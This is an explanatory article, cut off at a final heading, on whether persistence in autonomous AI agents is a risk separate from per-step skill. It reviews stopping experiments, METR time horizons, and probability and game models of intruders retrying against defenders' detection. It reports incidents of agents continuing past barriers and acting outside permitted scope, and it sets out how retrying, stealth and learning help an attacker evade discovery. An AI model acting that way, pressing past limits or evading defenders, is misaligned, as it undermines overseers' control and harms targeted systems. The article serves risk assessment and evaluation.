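# Persistence as a separate risk factor in autonomous AI agents

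## What is persistence, and how does it differ from skill at each step?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Agents can now work for hours or days at a stretch. An agent's skill at each step might lead it to do harm, and so might its persistence, which here means that it keeps working for a long time, remembers what failed and tries again after setbacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on one such long-running model, persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

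Definitions of an agent vary slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and works with little or no human oversight. The terms for the parts of an agent's work come mostly from testing. A step is one action and its result. A run is one execution of a task from start to end, and the trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, also names the harness, the software that passes the model's actions to the tools and feeds the results back. Testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The harness can affect persistence without any change to the model, by supplying a memory or keeping the work from ending.

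A threat model describes who could cause harm, by what route, with what abilities and against what defences. A householder who fits a lock and an alarm to stop an opportunist with a crowbar at the back window has a threat model. They would need a different one for a burglar who comes back every night for a year. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends threat modelling as a way to find vulnerabilities.

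In computer security, an advanced persistent threat (APT) is an organised, usually state-backed group that pursues chosen targets over months or years. The standard definition, in the US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, requires sophisticated expertise and large resources. The group must also pursue its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapt to the defenders' efforts and keep up the contact with the target that its aims need. Because the definition requires both skill and persistence, the label alone doesn't show how much of the damage comes from either.

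### Endurance, memory and another try

Endurance is the ability to keep working coherently on one goal as the work grows longer. A translator has it if a novel's characters have the same names and voices on page 400 as on page 1. Carry-over memory is a record of earlier attempts that a later attempt, session or agent can use. Someone trying unlabelled keys in a lock keeps such a record by putting each key that fails in a separate pile. A renewed attempt is another try at the same goal after a failure, by the same route or a new one. For example, a caller who finds the line busy might call again later or write a letter instead.

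In practice, agents can show one part of persistence without another. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, had agents collect a set number of matching items from software projects while a checker counted the distinct valid ones. With an ordinary harness, about 88% of what the small model gpt-4.1-mini submitted was duplicates. It tried many times but kept almost no usable record of its attempts. Agents can also remember what they need and still fail to follow through. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI assistants whose work stretches over several days, found that nearly half of all failures arose after the assistant had obtained the main facts it needed in good time.

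*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides persistence differently, into six kinds, and recommends that researchers report each one separately. One kind is "authority persistence", where an agent keeps its passwords or permissions after the job that required them. Retained authority can make an agent more dangerous, but the three-part definition leaves it out because it is part of the agent's circumstances.

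### Able to continue, inclined to continue

An agent may stop even when it is able to continue. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) allowed two models up to 2,000 turns (a turn is one response from the model) to develop working attacks from known software flaws in a test environment. The agent stopped before reaching the limit in 96.7% of one model's runs and 92.7% of the other's, sometimes after declaring further progress impossible. The researchers then had the harness tell the agents to continue and provide summaries of their earlier work. On 21 tasks that a stronger model had already solved in full, the score of the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 32.4% to 53.3%, and better handling of the summaries raised it to 67.0%. The agent already had much of the ability it needed, but scored lower at first partly because it was not inclined to use that ability and partly because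 it lacked a good record of what it had tried.

The opposite fault is continuing when the agent should stop. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept consulting sources whose results they had judged useless. When the experimenters doubled the number of actions allowed, agents that knew their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to a failing source, but their answers were no more accurate.

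A small comparison with people suggests that persistence and skill can vary independently. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game from an earlier human study. Players accept offers of animals to fill nets, and may drop one goal for another. GPT-5 chose as well as the human players after switching goals, but it kept its current goal for too long and filled fewer nets. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as the humans but still finished fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse after switching. This is a toy task, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but the two models fell short for different reasons, which a single measure of ability would not show.

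The inclination to carry on past a limit is the safety concern. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats every attempt as having four possible outcomes: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely, acts outside its permitted scope, or continues to another attempt. Of 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026, thirteen involved agents that continued rather than stopped, and five gave no information on stopping. An agent that meets a barrier and hands the problem back to its user rarely produces an incident report, so the reports over-represent agents that continued. Continuing was common in the reported incidents, but the count doesn't measure how often continuing leads to an incident.

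### Footholds, copies and budgets

Security manuals use "persistence" more narrowly. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, covers how an intruder keeps access to a system across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. A few lines of malicious code that start up with the computer can keep that access for years with no goal, memory or judgment. An agent that spends a week on a geometry problem is persistent in the broader sense, even though it hasn't broken into anything.

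Running many copies of an agent at once can also look like persistence, and can sometimes replace it. It can help when a task needs many separate tries, such as finding the key that opens a door, but not when one agent has to work through a sequence, such as reading a novel. If one agent has a chance F of reaching some outcome within its budget, and N copies share nothing and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − (1 − F)^N. As Bouke points out, this does not in general equal the chance for one agent with N times the budget. The copies may also not be independent, since copies of the same model in the same environment may all fail at the same place. Once the copies write their findings into a common record, the group has carry-over memory, and it is harder to distinguish from one persistent agent. Whether such sharing works like one larger budget has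 to be tested.

Finally, a token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one run. It limits how long an agent can keep trying, but the experiments on stopping show that an agent may leave it unused or waste it.

### Two imagined agents

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the attempt. An expert agent gets each step right 95% of the time, so it completes an attempt with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If it fails, it gives up. A less skilled but persistent agent gets each step right 80% of the time, so it completes an attempt with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If it fails, it starts again the next working day, so it can make up to about 22 attempts in a month.

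| Attempts allowed | Expert that quits after a failure | Plodder that tries again | Expert, if it tried again too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 11% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 29% | 94% |
| 9 | 60% | 64% | over 99% |
| 22 | 60% | 92% | over 99% |

The expert scores far higher than the plodder on a test with one attempt. Evaluators call this score pass@1, and they call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. By the ninth attempt, the plodder is more likely than the expert to have succeeded, and the same is true over the whole month.

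The example makes the simplifying assumptions that failures have no consequences, nobody notices them, and each attempt is independent of the others. A plodder that remembered its earlier attempts would do better than the table shows, but it would still never succeed at a task wholly beyond its ability. The last column also shows an advantage of skill, since the stubborn expert takes three attempts and the stubborn plodder takes 22. That difference matters a lot when each failed attempt risks discovery.

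### The claim, weak and strong

The weak claim is that persistence adds risk that tests of skill miss. If so, two agents with the same score on short tests could pose quite different dangers. The strong claim is that persistence changes threat models more than per-step skill does. The weak claim could easily be true even if the strong claim is false.

Existing tests are not well designed to check even the weak form. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 79, running out of budget counted only as a failure, so the results don't distinguish agents that had failed for good from those that were still trying when the budget ran out.

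The main rival view is that endurance is only high per-step skill seen from a distance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the arithmetic behind it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error is fatal, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can finish with success rate s is then about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

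An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A short test would barely detect the improvement, even though the feasible task is ten times longer. The same reasoning could explain the steady rise in agents' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability). If accuracy per step alone explains why agents can complete longer tasks, persistence is not a separate property to worry about, and evaluators need only measure skill finely enough.

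The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. Ruling out correction also rules out renewed attempts, which can make a large difference. The plodder's chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about two in ten billion. If it could notice and redo each failed step, it would need about 125 tries on average to complete all hundred.

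The same researchers' experiment gave evidence against constant accuracy. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. The plan and the knowledge were both supplied, so only execution could fail. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. That difference alone is consistent with the rival view, since 99% and 99.9% both look nearly perfect in a sample of 100. The rival view is harder to reconcile with the decline in accuracy per turn as the run went on. Planting errors in a model's earlier answers lowered accuracy further, because models became more likely to err after seeing their own mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering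 did not have this fault, so it may be limited to one generation, and the rival view may fit newer models better.

The disagreement is over whether evaluators can predict how an agent will do on the thousandth step by carefully measuring its performance on the first steps. A defender of the rival view could reply that skill at step 100 is still skill. But if "skill" covers whatever an agent does at any depth of any task, no result could prove the view wrong, and it is no use to anyone who has only short tests to go on.

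Time-to-failure analysis, the method of *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), could test whether persistence is separate from skill at each step. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If persistence is just skill at each step, the hazard rate should stay flat and match the error rate on single steps. If persistence is separate, the rate should rise or fall over a run, and agents that perform equally well on short tasks should perform differently on long ones.

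Other evidence comes from changing the support for persistence around a model without changing the model itself. Cai and colleagues tested this on tasks made up of deliberately easy units of work. In one harness, gpt-5.4 reached its target in 31% of collection tasks. This rose to 47% when the harness prevented it from finishing early, and to 69% when the harness also tracked what it had already searched and submitted. These results support treating persistence as separate from skill at each step, at least for that model. However, with an off-the-shelf memory system, gpt-4.1-mini completed none of the 36 tasks while gpt-5.4 completed 72%, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of skill to benefit from a record of its work. Kang and colleagues' results are also mixed. Telling agents to continue raised their scores with no change in the model, but one of the two models gained only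 about half as much on the harder tasks as on the easier ones.

Some results that seem to favour skill are weaker evidence than they look. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) added a memory layer to agents that test computer systems for weaknesses and found no improvement, which would fit planning ability being the limit. But the agents in its controlled comparison never forgot anything important, so the extra memory had no chance to help.

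The strong form of the claim needs more evidence than this. Researchers would have to vary skill and persistence separately against the same defences, and compare how much each changes the harm done, the routes open to an attacker and the defences that still hold. The strong form fails if a modest gain in skill gets an agent through barriers that a thousand patient attempts would not. It gains support if persistence alone defeats a defence that had relied on intruders getting bored.

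## How do skill, repeated attempts and the chance of being caught combine?

An agent gains a lot from trying again if its attempts sometimes succeed and it notices its failures but nobody else does. Elementary probability shows how much, starting with the case where a single error is fatal.

### Retrying a step

Suppose a task has n = 32 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p = 0.9. If it can't recover from an error, its chance of finishing is p^n, or about 3.4%.

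Now suppose the agent notices when a step fails and can make up to k tries at each step. A step stops it only if all k tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finishing becomes

[1 − (1 − p)^k]^n.

Two tries per step raise the chance from 3.4% to 72%, and three raise it to 97%. With one try per step, the agent would have to be 99.9% accurate to reach 97%. It needs only about 36 tries on average to get through the 32 steps, whereas an agent that had to return to the start after every error would need about 281. Longer tasks require only a few more tries per step. With up to eight, the same agent could finish a million steps with 99% probability.

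All of this depends on the agent noticing its failures. If it overlooks one failure in ten, and an overlooked failure ruins the task, its chance of completing the task with three tries per step falls from 97% to about 69%. Unlimited tries would raise it only to 70%. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a door that stays locked. Recognising failure is a skill, so even in this simple case the effect of persistence depends partly on skill.

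An agent that can't check its answers can sometimes vote on them instead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in a version that takes over a million moves. Their system asked for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, it wins with probability

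1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

If each vote is 90% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes, the chance of success is about 99.86% per step and 96% over 32 steps, nearly as good as noticing every failure. The system made all its moves without an error, and fairly small models were enough.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Otherwise, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to win. An agent that can check its work doesn't have this limit and can succeed with a method that works one time in a thousand. Voting also fails if the samples share the same error, which is partly why Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers. They divided the task into steps themselves, so their result shows that repetition can replace a better model once someone has broken up the work, but not that it can replace the ability to plan.

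### When failures can lead to discovery

So far, failures have cost only time. An intruder's failures may also alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to discovery with probability d, which ends the campaign. The intruder gets another attempt only if the last one failed and nobody noticed, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is therefore p, on the second qp, on the third q²p, and so on. Adding up the first m terms gives the chance of success within m attempts:

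p(1 − q^m) / (1 − q).

As m grows, q^m shrinks towards zero. Since 1 − q equals p + (1 − p)d, the chance of eventual success is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

For an intruder whose attempts succeed 1% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a failure leads to discovery | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
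| 1% | 9% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The campaign lasts 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, which is close to 1/(p + d) when both probabilities are small. An intruder willing to make that many attempts has about 63% of the chance of success that unlimited attempts would give, and one willing to make three times as many has about 95% of it. If a tenth of failures lead to discovery, 1/(p + d) is about nine attempts, and being willing to continue for years adds almost nothing to the chance of success. If one failure in a thousand leads to discovery, 1/(p + d) is about 91 attempts.

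An intruder could become more skilled, doubling p, or stealthier, halving d. With no limit on attempts, the two changes have almost the same effect when p is small, because the odds of success against discovery are p to (1 − p)d. Starting from the 9% in the bottom row of the table, either change raises the chance of eventual success to about 17%. With a limit of ten attempts, doubling p raises the chance from 6% to 12%, while halving d raises it only to 8%. With a single attempt, doubling p still doubles the chance of success, but halving d doesn't change it, because stealth helps only if the intruder tries again.

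Real intrusions usually involve several barriers. If an intruder retries each of n barriers until it gives way or someone notices, the chance of passing them all is the eventual-success formula raised to the power n. With 32 barriers and a 1% chance that a failure leads to discovery, an intruder who is 90% accurate gets through about 97% of the time. At 50% accuracy this falls to 73%, and at 10% it falls to 6%. More skilled intruders finish sooner and are caught less often because they fail fewer times. The average number of failures is n(1 − p)/p, or about 4, 32 and 288 in these three cases. Improving from 90% to 99% accuracy cuts that average from 3.6 to 0.3, though the improvement may look minor on a test of single steps.

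The assumption that d stays constant favors the intruder, because defenders who add up weak signals become more likely to react with each failure. If d starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every failure, the eventual chance of success falls from 91% to about 31%. But an intruder who can wait a week between attempts may attract less attention than one who makes them all in an hour. In that case waiting lowers d, and persistence raises the chance of success by more than the extra attempts alone would.

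The number of attempts plays a fairly small role in one set of risk estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, then estimated how AI would change each factor. The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in risk. In some scenarios, the estimators expected the risk of detection by police, or a lack of infrastructure, to limit the number of attacks each attacker launched.

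This is only weak evidence against persistence as a separate risk factor. An "attempt" in these models is a whole attack, so any benefit from retrying a step within an attack would appear as a higher chance of success. The models also have no separate factor for getting caught. A language model playing various experts produced the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

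### When failures are related

The formulas so far treat attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half of all targets are impossible for an intruder to breach, and that each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate on a first attempt is still 1%. But if we ignore the chance of being caught, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts on the same target succeeds falls from 63% to 43%. With unlimited attempts, it approaches 50% rather than 100%.

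Repeated failures are also evidence that the target is impossible. After a hundred failures, the probability that it is impossible has risen from 50% to 88%, and the next attempt has about a 0.2% chance of working, compared with 1% for an attempt on a new target. A criminal who wants anyone's money should therefore switch targets, which is also a form of persistence if the goal is money, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files can't switch.

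Mathematics tests with problems of varying difficulty show the same effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by a family of small language models at 128 problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple retry formula predicts. The average across all problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems with very low success rates remained unsolved long after the others.

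*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same pattern by averaging (1 − p)^k, the chance of failing k times in a row, over problems with different success rates p. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is 1/(k + 1), so 9% of the problems remain unsolved after ten attempts. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 50%, only 0.1% would remain. With an even spread, each halving of the number of unsolved problems requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts. Progress would be slower still if more of the problems were very hard.

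Pooling easy and hard tasks can also distort measurements of endurance. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that an agent's hazard rate will appear to fall across the pooled tasks even if it is constant on each one. A changing hazard rate is therefore not enough to show that persistence is separate from skill.

Related failures reduce the value of repeated attempts, but they can make a long chain of steps easier to finish. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of all tasks, and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but it now finishes a 32-step task without recovery about 50% of the time instead of 3.4%. Starting again after a failure almost never helps, because the agent fails only on the hard tasks, where each run has less than a one in a thousand chance of success.

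### Learning between attempts

An agent that remembers earlier attempts may improve over time. Even a list of what failed can help. Someone with a hundred keys, one of which fits, is certain to open the door within a hundred tries if they set aside each key that fails. If they forget which keys they have tried and pick at random each time, their chance of opening it in a hundred tries is only 63%.

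Learning can also offset a high risk of discovery. The intruder who starts with a 1% chance of success and faces a 10% chance of discovery after each failure has a 9% chance of eventually succeeding without learning. If the intruder learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, eventual success rises to about 37%. Doubling the starting skill without any learning raised it only to 17%. This rate of learning is an assumption, and a high one if the failures reveal little.

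A record of failures can also hurt performance, since some of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested made more errors after seeing their own mistakes. Such models might do better starting a new run with a short note of what failed than continuing the same run.

### FlipIt: paying to take control

The discovery formula treats a campaign as a search for one success, but many intruders want continuing access, and defenders can remove them without stopping them from coming back. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, such as a break-in by the attacker or a software reinstall by the defender. Moves always work, but players can't see who is in control until they move. Each player tries to maximise their share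 of time in control, minus a penalty for moving.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, starting at random times. Suppose the defender moves every D days and the attacker less often, every A days. The attacker then breaks in during a fraction D/A of the defender's intervals and keeps control for half an interval on average, which makes the attacker's share of the time D/(2A). If a break-in costs the attacker as much as c days of control are worth, the net benefit is

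(D/2 − c) / A.

This is negative whenever D is less than 2c. If the defender moves that often, every break-in is a loss for the attacker, who does best to give up, however skilled or patient. Moving that often is worthwhile for the defender only if each move takes few resources.

When neither side can gain by changing pace, each side's share of control depends on how much effort a move takes. Suppose a move takes effort worth one day of control for the defender and a day and a half for the attacker. The defender then moves every three days and the attacker every four and a half, and the attacker is in control a third of the time. If the attacker's effort per move falls to half a day, the attacker moves every two days and the defender every four, and the attacker is in control three-quarters of the time. The attacker's success rate is 100% in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the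 lower effort per attempt. This is a reason to worry about agents that can repeat tedious work with little effort.

Memory is useful in this game only if the defender is predictable. An attacker who finds out when the defender last moved can strike just after each scheduled clean-up and keep control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by choosing intervals at random from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last move then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best response is then to return to moving at regular intervals.

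Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys and refreshing virtual machines (simulated computers that an operator can rebuild from a clean copy). *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended it to several resources, since real systems rarely have only one. The basic game is an extreme case because an attacker who loses control can always return with the same effort, whereas in the discovery formula the first detection ends the campaign for good. Most real defenders are probably somewhere in between, since they fix the flaw that let the intruder in but not every other flaw.

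### Waiting for the right moment

An attacker can also be patient by waiting to act. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) considers an attacker who has a working way into a target's computers, called a resource, and must choose when to use it. The attacker knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of different future stakes. Using the resource may expose it, but while the attacker waits, the target may happen to fix the flaw.

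Two probabilities describe the resource. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker uses it now. "Persistence", P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker doesn't use it. This is a shelf life, and has nothing to do with an agent's persistence. The attacker sets a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance that they do so in a given period, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of one unit of gain next period. The value of the resource is then

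V = uG / [(1 − wP) + uw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev work through an example where the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. With a shelf life of 0.8 and stealth of only 0.1, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3. If stealth rises to 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, so the attacker should use it at every opportunity. A longer shelf life favors waiting. When stealth is half the shelf life, raising the shelf life from 0.1 to 1 raises the best threshold from 1 to 4. Waiting is also more attractive if a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. A thief selling stolen card numbers has no reason to wait, because the stakes are much the same every day.

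Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with four cases. Early use of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, made sense because it probably had a short shelf life, since it relied on several unknown flaws at once, and it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was easy to notice, but the stakes may have seemed high enough to justify haste. Chinese military espionage is harder to explain, because it continued when the stakes were moderate. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers expected a short shelf life, or good stealth against some targets. In the fourth case, which was not a cyberattack, China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a 2010 dispute with Japan. They judge that China acted too soon, and the cutoff led other countries to develop their own supplies.

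These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, since Axelrod and Iliev mostly inferred stealth and shelf life from the events they wanted to explain. Still, the model includes a risk that the discovery formula leaves out, that a success can expose an attacker as easily as a failure can. It also implies that a quiet period is poor evidence of safety, because a capable attacker may be waiting. Axelrod and Iliev expect a busier market in unknown flaws to shorten shelf lives and so encourage earlier use. AI agents that find flaws quickly could have the same effect, which would make waiting less rewarding even as repeated attempts became cheaper.

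### When persistence or skill has the larger effect

Dividing the chance of eventual success by the chance on the first attempt gives the most that repetition can contribute when attempts are independent and the intruder doesn't learn. It multiplies the chance of success by at most

1 / [p + (1 − p)d].

For an intruder who succeeds on 1% of attempts, repeated attempts multiply the chance of success by about 91 if one failure in a thousand leads to discovery, and by about 9 if one in ten does. For an intruder who succeeds on 90% of attempts, repetition raises the chance of success by at most about a ninth. Persistence therefore has its largest effect on agents with a low but nonzero chance of success per attempt, when failures take little effort and are seldom noticed. Saving progress between steps and learning from failures both increase the effect.

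Skill matters more than repeated attempts when an agent would otherwise have no chance of success. In the example where half the targets were impossible, raising the success rate on those targets from zero to 2% would raise the eventual success rate from 50% to 100%, which extra attempts alone could not do. Skill also matters more when each failure is likely to raise the alarm, when there is time for only a few attempts, or when a long task contains errors that the agent doesn't notice.

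To tell which case applies, evaluators need the success rate on each barrier, not just an average score, especially where the rate is close to zero. Measuring this takes many attempts. A hundred failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of almost 3%, and at that rate a patient agent would probably get through within a few dozen more tries. A test like this shows how many problems a model never solved, but not how low its success rate is on each of them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the spread of success rates, matching the share of problems below what the test can detect to the share observed, and use it to predict the gains from further attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, this was much more accurate than extending the observed trend. Relying on such a curve would still be risky for a barrier unlike any in the test.

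Evaluators also need to measure how often an agent notices its own failures, how much its chance of success improves after each one, and whether it tends to fail on the same targets. The resources each attempt takes also matter, because they limit how many attempts an attacker will make.

The chance of discovery may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, while targets can report only the attacks they detect and often don't disclose those. Public records therefore can't show what fraction of failed attempts went unnoticed. Defenders could estimate it by attacking their own systems and counting how many failed attempts nobody reported. They would need to continue for weeks, since the hundredth failure may be much more likely to raise an alarm than the first.

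## Can benchmarks separate endurance from skill?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete as an agent, with difficulty expressed as the time a skilled person needs. A twelve-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work for twelve hours without losing its way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a "two-hour" task in half an hour.

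### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and each task's length was the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, took seconds. A longer one, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took eight hours.

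Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six), and each run counted as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results. It gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

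METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The horizon therefore depends partly on persistence. Kwa and colleagues examined why a sample of runs failed. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating failed actions and 8 involved giving up too early. Of 32 failures by the later model o1, only 2 involved repeating failed actions, but 16 involved giving up too early.

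More than half the failures in each sample therefore came from how the agent continued or stopped, rather than from poor planning or reasoning. But an agent may give up because it doesn't know what to do next, so some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill. Better reasoning and greater willingness to continue would both lengthen the horizon, so readers can't tell from a single number which one improved.

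### The figures for late 2026

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Models then began to outgrow the tasks. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The uncertainty was still wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

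*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November 2026. The update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

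These figures apply mainly to self-contained tasks that a computer can score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A model that can complete a week of computer-scored work can therefore still fail at a task that needs judgment.

The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handled these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

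The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

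A model can have a substantial time horizon without working through a long series of steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes on its own set of tasks when the model answers without writing out any reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). A model that answers at once has little opportunity to lose track of its goal, so this horizon reflects skill much more than endurance.

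### A half-life for agents

If horizons don't measure endurance directly, the shape of the curve might still contain evidence about it. Ord proposed in 2025 that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. Success then falls by half with each additional stretch of length h, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, a 50% chance of completing one day's work means a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The same formula applies to a chain of equally difficult steps, which fits the view that endurance is only per-step skill repeated over many steps. It would also suggest that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

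The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

The constant hazard rate model didn't fit people as well. They succeeded on about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

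The agents' ratios were a little off as well. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant hazard rate predicts about three times. Later analysts therefore tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ].

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A κ of 0.7 makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the measurements. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind and wrote in February 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

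If an agent that had already worked for ten hours were less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started, that would be important evidence that persistence is a separate property. Evaluators who extrapolated from short tests would then underestimate what the agent could do.

### Why the curve can't settle it

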